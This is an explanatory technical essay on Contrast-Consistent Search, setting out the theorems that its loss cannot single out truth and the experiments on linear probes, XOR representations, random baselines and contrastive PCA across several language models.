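$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[g_i - (1 - (1 - g_i))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{g_i,\, 1 - g_i\}^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is zero because either $g_i$ or $1-g_i$ is zero. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe does better. The final prediction is

$$\tilde p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_i + 1 - (1 - g_i)\right) = g_i$$

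so the probe answers every question exactly as the chosen labelling does.

Four questions are enough to see what this means. The first two are examples from Burns and colleagues:

- A: Are cats mammals? (yes)
- B: Is 22 + 59 = 237? (no)
- C: Is Paris in France? (yes)
- D: Are whales fish? (no)

Four yes-or-no questions have $2^4 = 16$ possible labellings. The table lists them in pairs of opposites, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" in the order A, B, C, D. The accuracy column uses the 2022 scoring rule, which takes the higher of the two accuracies in each pair.

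| Labelling | Opposite | Property that gives the first labelling | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0101 | The correct answer is "yes" | 0 | 100 |
| 1001 | 0110 | The question is about animals | 0 | 50 |
| 1100 | 0011 | The question is in the first half of the list | 0 | 50 |
| 1111 | 0000 | None: the answer is always "yes" | 0 | 50 |
| 1000 | 0111 | The question mentions cats | 0 | 75 |
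| 0100 | 1011 | The question contains a number | 0 | 75 |
| 0010 | 1101 | The question mentions a city | 0 | 75 |
| 0001 | 1110 | The question mentions whales | 0 | 75 |

To produce 1001, for instance, a probe gives probability 1 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are whales fish? Yes", and probability 0 to the "yes" texts of the other two questions. It gives each "no" text the opposite value from the matching "yes" text. The probe's answers are perfectly consistent and confident, but half of them are wrong.

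On the same questions, supervised cross-entropy with the correct answers as labels is close to zero only for probes that produce 1010. Labels are a constraint, so removing them increases the number of labellings that count as a good solution from one to 16, or to $2^{600}$ with 600 questions.

A probe that ends in a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it can only approach zero loss. All 16 labellings can still have the same loss. If the probe outputs 0.99 and 0.01 where the proof uses 1 and 0, the loss is 0.0001 for each labelling. The proof also requires that the probe can distinguish all the texts by their hidden states. This is almost certainly possible, as Pimentel and colleagues also assumed.

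### Any probe can be turned into any other labelling

Real probes do not reach zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem shows that any trained probe, whatever its loss, can be changed to give any chosen labelling without changing that loss. True answers therefore have no advantage in loss, even among imperfect probes.

The original confidence loss has to be repaired first. It rewards a probability near 0 but not one near 1, so reversing a probe's answers can change its loss. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this downward bias and use a symmetric version instead:

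$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p_i^+,\; p_i^-,\; 1-p_i^+,\; 1-p_i^-\}^2$$

For a probe that gives every text the same probability, the symmetric loss has two minima, at 0.4 and 0.6, while the original loss has one, at 0.4. More importantly, replacing each probability p in a pair with 1 − p only reorders the four numbers in the brackets, so their minimum stays the same.

The construction uses a version of "exclusive or" that also works on probabilities:

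$$a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

If $b$ is 0 the result is $a$, and if $b$ is 1 the result is $1-a$. So $b$ works as a switch that either leaves $a$ alone or reverses it. Let $f_i$ be the trained probe's answer to question $i$, written as 1 or 0, and $g_i$ the answer somebody would like it to give instead. The switch is $s_i = f_i \oplus g_i$, which is 0 where the two already agree and 1 where they differ. The new probe is

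$$p_i'^{+} = p_i^+ \oplus s_i, \qquad p_i'^{-} = p_i^- \oplus s_i$$

Where the switch is 1, the consistency loss becomes

$$\left[(1-p_i^+) - (1-(1-p_i^-))\right]^2 = \left[1 - p_i^+ - p_i^-\right]^2$$

This equals the old loss because the expression in the brackets only changes sign. The confidence loss is unchanged for the reason given above. The final prediction goes from $\tilde p_i$ to $1 - \tilde p_i$, which reverses the answer.

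Suppose a probe has answered all four example questions correctly, with varying confidence, and somebody wants it to detect animals instead. The labelling has to go from 1010 to 1001, so the switch is on for C and D:

| Question | Old $p^+$, $p^-$ | Old answer | Switch | New $p^+$, $p^-$ | New answer | Loss, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2 | yes | 0 | 0.9, 0.2 | yes | 0.02 |
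| B | 0.3, 0.8 | no | 0 | 0.3, 0.8 | no | 0.05 |
| C | 0.8, 0.1 | yes | 1 | 0.2, 0.9 | no | 0.02 |
| D | 0.4, 0.7 | no | 1 | 0.6, 0.3 | yes | 0.10 |

The average loss is 0.0475 before and after, but accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%.

The theorem is stated for every probe, but it doesn't hold when a final prediction is exactly 0.5, because reversing 0.5 gives 0.5 again and the answer doesn't change. This happens on every question for a probe that gives every text the same probability. A trained probe will almost never predict exactly 0.5, so the exception doesn't matter in practice.

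A low loss alone is therefore no evidence that a probe's answers are correct, since a probe giving any other set of answers could reach the same loss. In their companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that if CCS works, it is not because the loss implies it would. To say that it works is then to make "an empirical claim about inductive biases", meaning the tendencies of the probe's form, the optimiser, the model and the prompt to favour some solutions over others.

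In the 2022 experiments, CCS scored much higher than it would have if training had picked a labelling at random, which would have given barely above 50% accuracy even with the better sign. Something led it towards the correct answers, at least on those models and datasets, but the theorems show that the loss cannot distinguish correct answers from other consistent ones.

### What the theorems do not prove

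Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that they prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. The switch in the second theorem depends arbitrarily on the question, so in general nobody should expect a single weighted sum to reproduce it. In the companion post, they add that the burden of proof should be on the other side, because nobody has shown why we should expect linear probes to find knowledge without also finding many other things.

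That seems fair, but it doesn't refute all of the original claim. Burns and colleagues wrote about features in a language model, and most of the $2^{600}$ labellings of a training set don't correspond to anything a model represents. The theorems show that consistency and confidence are not enough to identify truth, but they don't establish how many of the properties a model represents would pass the same test.

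Not every property gives a probe a low loss. For example, a probe that only detects whether a question is about animals gives the same probability to both texts of a pair, since both contain the same question. On "Are cats mammals?" it gives 1 and 1, for a symmetric loss of 1, which is far worse than guessing. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to a combination of the property and the last word, giving a high probability to "yes" after a question about animals and to "no" after any other question.

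A reader raised this difficulty in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post. The replies point out that the intended solution has the same form. Whether the text "Are cats mammals? No" is true also depends on a combination of the correct answer and the last word. So the form of the probe doesn't favor truth over the other combinations. The result depends on which of them the model encodes, and how prominently.

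### Are there only a few candidates?

Farquhar and colleagues reject Burns's first hypothesis. They argue that language models can represent a great many features, and that a model predicting internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, along with various superstitions. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation, so each could satisfy CCS as well as the model's own belief does. They concede in the post that they have conceptual reasons for this view but no solid empirical evidence.

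The number of candidates may matter less than it appears. Picking one of a million would take only 20 bits, which twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions with known answers could supply. Getting those answers is harder, because the model's belief and its representation of human opinion usually agree on the questions that people can label correctly. Farquhar and colleagues similarly doubt that the model's knowledge would be easy to recognise even on a short list. Besides human opinions, a capable model might represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the claim under investigation, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason.

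They also doubt that a real system would have mostly coherent probabilities, because working out the probability of one claim from everything else a model believes takes a great deal of computation, even approximately. This objection is weaker against CCS than against more ambitious proposals, because it is much easier for a model to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one than to keep all of its beliefs coherent.

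### The comparison with disentanglement

Farquhar and colleagues liken their result to a finding by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that disentangled representations, which encode the separate factors behind the data in separate parts, seemingly cannot be identified without supervision. The CCS objective also leaves its intended target undetermined, so if a probe reaches that target, the reason must lie outside the objective.

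Adding supervision does not easily solve the problem, because there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows. The theorems concern only the CCS loss, not every method that avoids labels. Burns later co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation* with Wen, Ankner and colleagues. *Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that its method is competitive with training on human labels on common misconceptions and mathematics.

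### Which kind of complexity does it control?

Training without labels does not reduce a probe's capacity. A linear CCS probe has the same form as a supervised linear probe and can express the same labellings. If the probe need not be linear, the first theorem shows that it can produce any of these labellings at zero loss. Training without labels also does not shorten the description of the trained probe, because neither part of the loss penalizes complicated weights.

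Training without labels does limit the information a probe gets from labels to one bit per test set, which sets the probe's sign. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain a CCS probe's accuracy, though they can always explain part of a supervised probe's. But the usual check, Hewitt and Liang's control task, is useless for CCS. The task replaces the correct answers with random ones, and CCS would train exactly the same probe because it never uses the answers. That probe would match about half of the random labels whatever it had learned. Its selectivity would be its accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points, which adds no information beyond that accuracy.

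## How much does the restriction to linear probes exclude?

Farquhar and colleagues' theorems cover probes of any form, but CCS probes are normally linear. A linear probe may still be able to fit any labelling of the few hundred questions in a training set, because a hidden state has a thousand or more entries and the probe has a weight for each. Linearity is a much stronger restriction on new questions, although a linear probe can still track properties other than truth.

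### Fitting any labelling of the training questions

How many training questions a linear CCS probe can memorise follows from a short derivation in linear algebra (it is not a published result about CCS). Take $n$ contrast pairs whose hidden states have $d$ entries, and write the sum and the difference of the two normalised hidden states in each pair as

$$s_i = \tilde h_i^+ + \tilde h_i^-, \qquad \delta_i = \tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$$

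1. Set $b = 0$ and choose a weight vector $w$ perpendicular to every $s_i$. Then $w \cdot \tilde h_i^- = -\,w \cdot \tilde h_i^+$, so $p_i^- = 1 - p_i^+$, and the consistency loss is exactly zero on every pair.
2. Normalisation makes the "yes" vectors sum to zero and the "no" vectors sum to zero, so the $s_i$ also sum to zero. They span at most $n-1$ dimensions, which leaves at least $d-n+1$ dimensions for $w$.
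3. With such a $w$, the probe answers "yes" to question $i$ if $w \cdot \delta_i$ is positive and "no" if it is negative. The $\delta_i$ sum to zero too, so $w$ has to meet only $n-1$ separate conditions to give each $w \cdot \delta_i$ a chosen value, provided the chosen values sum to zero. Any labelling that uses both answers allows such a choice, since the positive values can balance the negative ones.
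4. Multiply $w$ by a large number. Every probability moves towards 0 or 1, and the confidence loss falls towards zero.

Step 3 needs $d-n+1$ to be at least $n-1$, which is the same as

$$2n - 2 \le d$$

If this holds, and the centred vectors have no linear relations beyond the two that normalisation creates, a linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any labelling that uses both answers. This excludes only the labellings that answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything, which normalisation was designed to block.

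For the four example questions (cats, a sum, Paris and whales), six entries are enough to make 14 of the 16 labellings available. For example, to answer "yes" only to the question about cats, the probe can give the four "yes" texts weighted sums of 15, −5, −5 and −5, which add up to zero, and give each "no" text the opposite value. The average loss is then about 0.00003.

The same condition applies to the training sets that Burns and colleagues used. Hidden states have 1,024 entries in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J. COPA, a small dataset about causes and effects, has 300 training pairs per prompt wording, and each of the other datasets has 600.

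| Model | Training set | Pairs | Entries in a hidden state | Entries needed | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | COPA, one wording | 300 | 1,024 | 598 | Yes |
| UnifiedQA | Another dataset, one wording | 600 | 1,024 | 1,198 | No |
| GPT-J | Another dataset, one wording | 600 | 4,096 | 1,198 | Yes |
| GPT-J | Another dataset, nine wordings | 5,400 | 4,096 | 10,782 | No |

Such small datasets are common in this field. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that there can easily be fewer samples than dimensions, so the data do not vary along some directions.

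### Beyond the guarantee

UnifiedQA with 600 pairs misses the condition, but this excludes almost nothing. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways a hyperplane through the origin can divide $n$ points in $D$ dimensions. If the points are in general position, meaning that every $D$ of them are linearly independent, the number is

$$C(n, D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

Dividing this count by the $2^n$ possible labellings gives the share that a linear probe can produce, which equals the probability that $n-1$ fair coin tosses produce at most $D-1$ heads. The share is close to one when $n$ is well below $2D$, exactly one half at $n = 2D$, and close to zero when $n$ is well above $2D$.

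In the derivation, the points are the differences $\delta_i$ after removing any component along the sums, and $D = d-n+1$. For UnifiedQA, $D = 1{,}024 - 599 = 425$. Assuming the points are in general position, the share of labellings that a probe can reach with near-zero loss is therefore the probability of at most 424 heads in 599 tosses, which leaves fewer than one labelling in $10^{23}$ out of reach. The share would fall to one half only at about 683 pairs for UnifiedQA and 2,731 for GPT-J.

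By default, Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all of a dataset's prompt wordings together, about nine on average, and normalised each wording separately. Three wordings of 600 pairs would still fit within GPT-J's 4,096 entries, since they need 3,594, but four would need 4,792. With nine wordings, the sums alone can span 5,391 dimensions, so there may be no direction perpendicular to all of them.

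Pooling does not necessarily prevent memorisation. Cover's count assumes that the points are unrelated, but the nine versions of a question probably have similar hidden states, and any labelling of the questions gives all nine the same answer. If the nine versions were nearly identical after normalisation, the probe would effectively have to fit only about 600 pairs again. How much pooling restricts the probe depends on how strongly the wording affects the hidden states, which a count of dimensions cannot determine.

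### Overfitting

A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a linear probe has found anything. The 2022 paper illustrates CCS with a histogram of confident answers by UnifiedQA to COPA training questions, but it does not report the loss on test questions.

Fabien Roger measured the test loss when he reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so the hidden states clearly contained the answers. The test loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. Roger attributed this to severe overfitting. On new questions, the probes were often confident that both texts of a pair were true, or that both were false, which put many final predictions near 0.5.

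These probes could still be accurate, because a probe's answer depends only on which of the two texts gets the higher probability. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to the "yes" text and 0.70 to the "no" text. The consistency loss is $(0.95 - 0.30)^2 \approx 0.42$ and the confidence loss is $0.70^2 = 0.49$, for a total of about 0.91. The final prediction is $(0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625$, which is above 0.5, so the probe answers "yes".

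Roger also trained probes without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Their test loss was much worse and their accuracy somewhat lower. This fits the derivation, since step 4 reaches a near-zero loss by making the weights large, and weight decay limits their growth.

His results count against the original argument for CCS. Burns and colleagues expected consistency under negation to distinguish truth from other features, but some accurate probes were not consistent on new questions. The accuracy of those probes must come from how they rank the two texts, and ranking the texts correctly requires much less than assigning them coherent probabilities.

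### What a new question requires

Memorising a labelling of the training questions does not help a probe answer new ones. A probe can get a low loss on new questions only if its direction tracks something the model also computes for those questions.

A probe for an unrelated property must depend on both that property and the appended answer. Let $g$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell$ be 1 if the text ends in "yes" and 0 if it ends in "no". A consistent probe for the property must output 1 when $g$ and $\ell$ are equal and 0 when they differ, which is the negation of their exclusive-or, $g \oplus \ell$.

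A linear probe cannot compute whether $g$ and $\ell$ are equal from $g$ and $\ell$ separately. Suppose its weighted sum were $ug + v\ell + c$. The sum would have to be positive when both are 1 and when both are 0, and adding those two inequalities gives $u + v + 2c > 0$. It would also have to be negative when only one of them is 1, and adding the inequalities for those two cases gives $u + v + 2c < 0$, which contradicts the first result.

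Normalisation makes the problem worse. If a model stored the question in one part of the hidden state and the appended answer in another, subtracting the two means would remove the answer and leave both texts of a pair with identical vectors. Any probe, linear or not, would then give both texts the same probability, and its loss could not fall below 0.20. For a probe to achieve a lower loss, the model itself must have combined the question with the answer, and for a linear probe that combination must also lie along some direction.

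The restriction to linear probes excludes most of the $2^{600}$ labellings from the theorems. But truth, meaning whether the appended answer matches the correct one, is an exclusive-or, and a linear probe can find it only if the model encodes it linearly. Linearity would single out truth only if models linearly encoded this exclusive-or and few others.

### Do models encode arbitrary exclusive-ors?

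Sam Marks raised this issue in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post. He doubted their result that CCS had learned to detect a random word added to the text. The result implied that the model had a direction for the exclusive-or of the random word and the appended answer, and he saw no reason for the model to compute one. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that models do encode such combinations. If a model has separate directions for $a$, $b$ and $a \oplus b$, a later layer can read any yes-or-no function of $a$ and $b$ with a weighted sum, which could be useful in many contexts. Shah called the more general version of this claim speculation.

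In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) describes experiments he ran to refute the claim, which he thought was "absolutely bonkers". He took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained supervised linear probes on hidden states from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, using 80% of the texts for training and 20% for testing. He trained one probe to detect the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", a combination with no obvious use.

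The probes for exclusive-ors were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he tried, and he conceded that Shah had been right. They still worked when he centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, which removes a single feature just as CCS normalisation removes the appended answer. The scores come from held-out texts, so memorisation of the training set does not explain them.

Later tests in the comments were less clear. One reader tested a different model on a random sample of 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the name and for the sentiment each scored above 90%, but the probe for their exclusive-or reached at most 75%. Another commenter pointed out that a probe can get about 75% by computing "or" instead, because "or" and exclusive-or agree on three of the four combinations. So one would expect 75% even from a model that does not encode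 the exclusive-or at all. The same commenter found that the small model Pythia-70M exceeded this level only in its last layer at one stage of training.

In Marks's original experiments, some control probes scored well below 50%, probably because the small training and test sets were not independent. He repeated the probing on 10,000 texts as a check. The evidence supports the claim that large models sometimes encode exclusive-ors with no apparent purpose, but not the claim that they do so for every pair of features.

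### Where the exclusive-ors might come from

A model does not have to compute an exclusive-or deliberately for a linear probe to find it. For features with values 0 and 1,

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

The product $ab$ is "$a$ and $b$", so any unit that responds more strongly when both features are present supplies the missing term. Many units with weak responses of this kind might together supply it too. Marks thought this accumulation of weak signals was the most likely explanation, although he was surprised that unrelated features would produce a signal clean enough for near-perfect probes.

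Results from a copy of LLaMA whose weights he had shuffled led him to reject the simpler idea that exclusive-ors arise by chance in any large network. But a commenter's test suggests that chance can play some part. Exclusive-ors were readable in vectors passed through ten randomly initialised, untrained layers, as long as the input represented its features redundantly.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a toy network to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs, of which only three were active at a time. For any two inputs, the network's units fell into four classes that responded differently to the four combinations of values. Different weighted sums of these classes give "and", exclusive-or, or any other function of the two inputs, so training the network on one logical operation made all of them linearly readable.

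Reading the exclusive-or takes larger weights, however. In Newgas's simplified example, with one unit of each class, the shortest weight vector that reads the exclusive-or is about twice as long as the shortest that reads a single input. A supervised probe with weight decay would therefore tend to rely more on the plain feature. This helps to explain a result that had puzzled Marks. A truth probe trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:" transferred without trouble to statements beginning with "Bob:", although transfer from unnegated to negated statements was worse. If models encoded exclusive-ors as strongly as plain features, the probe should have dropped to chance on the "Bob:" statements, because it would have relied equally on "true" and on "true, exclusive-or Bob".

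The preference for plain features over combinations protects CCS less, because every candidate that can pass its consistency test, including truth, is a combination with the appended answer. Truth may still have an advantage if the model computes it for a purpose and the other combinations arise as by-products. Shah argued that useful combinations should be more prominent than incidental ones and expected the strangest exclusive-ors to be weakly represented.

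The evidence is good for one combination. Schouten and Bloem studied statements about cities in Llama-2-7B and found three perpendicular directions. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether the claim was true before any negation, and the third separated negated statements from unnegated ones. The truth of a statement is the exclusive-or of the other two properties, so this model uses the three-direction arrangement that Shah described, at least where the combination is useful to compute.

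Marks also thought that word associations could help explain the accuracy reported in 2022. Some of the prompts contain a film review followed by a claim that its sentiment is positive or negative. If a model encodes the exclusive-or of "the review contains *great*" and "the claim contains *positive*", and similar combinations for other words, a linear probe could add them up and answer many questions correctly without finding a judgement about truth.

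### How many candidates could a layer hold?

A hidden state can contain only a limited number of exclusive-ors. Another commenter on Marks's post used a theorem by Forster to show that, for $m$ features that vary freely, a hidden state needs at least $2^{m/2}$ entries to make the exclusive-or of every subset linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 entries per hidden state, so it could do this for at most 24 features.

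CCS can fail with far fewer combinations. A rival to truth requires only one exclusive-or, between a property of the question and the appended answer, so the number of possible rivals grows with the number of properties, not the number of their subsets. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that the number of features one layer can store in a form that later layers can easily read may be exponential in its number of neurons. This holds if only a few features are active on any one input, so it does not conflict with the limit for freely varying features.

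But storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. Newgas cites a result by Adler and Shavit that representing $m$ features can take as few as about $\log m$ neurons, while computing "and" for pairs of them takes about $\sqrt{m}\log m$. The number of neurons may therefore limit how many combinations a model computes, even if it has room to store more. These results are about idealised networks and don't establish how many combinations with an appended "yes" or "no" a real model computes.

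### Without the linear restriction

The nonlinear probes that Burns and colleagues also allowed have an easier task on new questions, because they do not need the exclusive-or to lie along a direction. It is enough that the two normalised hidden states differ in some way that depends on the property, and the probe can compute the rest. If both features are still readable, two hidden units suffice:

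$$a \oplus b = \max(a-b,\,0) + \max(b-a,\,0)$$

This makes more labellings available on new questions as well as on the training set.

*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) describes a related method, Glia, which can train probes with several hidden layers without labels. The probe ends in a softmax, which makes the probabilities of the possible answers sum to one, so Glia needs no consistency loss. It keeps a version of the confidence loss and adds a term that maximises entropy. If this term acts on the average answer over a batch, as in many clustering methods, it pushes the probe to use both answers equally often. That would exclude very little. About one in 31 labellings of 600 questions has exactly 300 of each answer, so requiring balance supplies about five of the 600 bits needed to pick out one labelling.

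The argument for nonlinear probes is that models do not encode everything along single directions. Some language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, and the months on another. Researchers have moved hidden states along these circles and changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A linear probe on the circle of days can detect Monday, or a run of neighbouring days, but not the set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. It can pick out 44 of the 128 possible sets of days, the number Cover's formula gives for seven points in a plane when the dividing line need not pass through the origin. If a model encoded its beliefs in a similar way, a linear probe could miss them.

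Dropping the restriction to linear probes altogether makes a probe's success meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher maps the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, changes the hidden states, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. These interventions make the test stricter than probing. Even so, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm.

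"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" argues that a linear map may miss information that the network encodes in another form, but that without linearity there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. Any choice of how complex the map can be requires an assumption about how models encode information. CCS makes such an assumption by using a linear probe, and its loss cannot replace that assumption.

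### What a linear probe can establish

The best argument for keeping probes linear is that they can do little computation of their own on new questions. Suppose a model is given the product of two large primes, and a linear probe on its hidden state reliably gives the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by three. Nobody knows an easy way to find that remainder without factorising the number, and a weighted sum of a few thousand entries cannot factorise it. If the probe succeeds on numbers it has never seen, the model must have done nearly all the computation, leaving at most a final step to the probe.

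The argument applies whether or not the probe had labels, but it requires a problem that is hard to solve from the raw text. Many questions in the 2022 datasets are easier than that. For example, a linear probe could judge the sentiment of a review from the word associations that Marks described. A test on arithmetic or long chains of inference would be more informative.

Even a convincing result on a hard problem would show only that the model had computed the answer, or something closely correlated with it. Predicting what a well-informed person would say about a hard question also takes a lot of computation, and a linear probe might read that prediction just as easily. A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. Marks notes that he would normally say a model "linearly represents" a feature only if the model itself used the corresponding direction, which his probes for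 exclusive-ors did not test.

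## Which of the many low-loss probes does training pick?

The CCS loss does not distinguish between the many probes that satisfy it, so the hidden states and the way training searches them must explain the accuracies reported in 2022. Several researchers have studied both.

### How well does an untrained probe do?

Burns and colleagues did not compare CCS with an untrained probe, but Fabien Roger did in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He scored the random weight vectors from which CCS starts, using whichever of the two signs gave higher accuracy, as the 2022 paper does. On some of the easier datasets, these random probes averaged about 75% accuracy.

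Trained probes still did much better. A co-author of the 2022 paper replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do this well on most models and datasets.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, tested CCS and random probes on five datasets, using hidden states from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo, and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA. Random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy and CCS 71.1%, so random probes achieved about two-thirds of CCS's margin over 50% without any training. In eight of the 20 combinations of dataset and hidden states, CCS was less accurate than the average random probe. On news topics with DeBERTa, for example, CCS scored 50.0% and random probes 65.5%.

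A random direction can do this well only if the correct answer has a large effect on the hidden states. A simplified calculation (not a published result) shows how large. Suppose the difference between the two normalised hidden states in pair $i$ is

$$\delta_i = y_i\, a\, u + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", with equally many of each. The vector $u$ has length one, $a$ is the size of the effect, and $\varepsilon_i$ is normally distributed noise spread evenly over many directions. The average accuracy of a random probe is then

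$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}}\right)$$

This equals 75% when $a^2$ equals the total variance of the noise, so the correct answer accounts for half of the variance in the differences. If it accounted for a tenth, a random probe would average about 60%. These shares are only rough guides because noise in real hidden states is not spread evenly, but they suggest that on the easiest datasets, the answer is one of the most prominent differences between the two texts of a pair.

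### Twenty perpendicular directions

If random directions work to some extent, there may be many good ones. Roger looked for them with recursive CCS, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. He trained one probe with CCS, then a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on.

After 20 rounds on all the datasets together, accuracy had fallen only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of the directions also tended to work well, so Roger estimated that identifying the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, far more than Burns had hoped.

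Burns, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, replied that what matters is how many of the probes are functionally different. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many different planes can separate them. This seems right for the questions Roger used. Two probes that are each correct on 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80%, so the 20 directions could well count as a single candidate in Burns's sense. But Burns's argument was about questions that people cannot answer. Probes that agree on film reviews might disagree on those questions, and recursive CCS did not test this.

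Another commenter explained how one feature can produce many good directions. If each of 20 entries in a hidden state contained the same quantity plus a little independent noise, a probe could read that quantity from any one of them. The 20 directions would be perpendicular even though the model represented only one quantity.

### Removing the difference of the means

Roger also found a single direction whose removal made the probes fail. Using the correct answers, he calculated the mean hidden state of the true texts and that of the false texts. He then removed the component of every hidden state along the difference between them:

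$$\hat h = h - (h \cdot \Delta)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference of the means, scaled to length one. Both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Roger concluded that one direction contained all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, and that CCS had not found it.

A toy example shows how this is compatible with the 20 good directions. Suppose every true text has the hidden state (1, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1). Either entry classifies the texts perfectly, and still does if the other is removed. The difference between the class means points along the diagonal, and removing the component in that direction turns every hidden state into (0, 0).

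The fall to chance is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. After the removal, true and false texts have the same mean, so for any weight vector $w$ the average of $w \cdot \hat h$ is the same in both groups. A linear probe can then succeed only if the groups differ in some other way, such as having different outliers. One commenter made up data in which two separate dimensions each predicted the label, and after the same procedure no linear classifier had decent accuracy. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks, though he pointed out that there are exceptions.

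This also weakens a conclusion that the 2022 paper's author drew from the result, that there "really is just functionally one truth-like feature/direction". The made-up data gave the same outcome even though it had two predictive features. The experiment does show that CCS is a poor tool for erasing information about truth from a model, which both sides accepted.

### Does CCS find the same direction every time?

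Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two directions are. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, positive or negative.

Roger ran CCS ten times from different starting points on each dataset and found that it always ended in roughly the same direction, at least where its accuracy was high. Fry and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.78 between CCS probes, ranging from 0.53 on GPT-Neo to 0.88 on UnifiedQA's decoder. Training is therefore much more likely to reach some of the many low-loss directions than others.

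That preference need not be for probes that answer correctly. On a dataset about whether one text implies another, CCS probes on UnifiedQA's encoder had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but their accuracy was about 52%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the similarity was 0.81 and accuracy was again about 52%. A supervised probe on the same hidden states scored 88.8% on BoolQ and contrastive PCA scored 78.0%, so the answers were readable, but CCS training had consistently picked out some other property.

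A probe's confidence doesn't reveal this kind of failure either. Fry and colleagues found that on BoolQ, CCS gave more extreme probabilities with UnifiedQA's encoder than with its decoder, where it was right 97.8% of the time. They recommend not treating the outputs as probabilities.

### Contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA finds a direction without using the CCS loss. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues included this version in the 2022 paper:

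1. Build contrast pairs and normalise the hidden states, as for CCS.
2. Subtract the "no" vector from the "yes" vector in each pair to get the difference $\delta_i$.
3. Find the direction of length one along which the differences have the greatest variance.
4. Put questions with a positive $w \cdot \delta_i$ in one group and those with a negative value in the other.

As with CCS, something else has to determine which group means "yes". Burns and colleagues also tried a search for the direction in which the differences fall most clearly into two clusters. These are the average accuracies:

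| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Contrastive PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Two-cluster search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

CCS was only about one point better than either alternative. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with inferring that contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that the consistency loss may not be very important. Their own experiments largely supported this. CCS and PCA made similar predictions, and on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, PCA and a standard clustering method also performed well and varied less between random seeds than CCS.

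The hidden state of a film review contains information about its length, genre and style, and PCA on single texts would probably find one of these. Both texts of a pair contain the same review, so most of this information cancels in the difference between their hidden states. The remaining information depends on the combination of the review and the appended answer, and includes whether the answer is correct.

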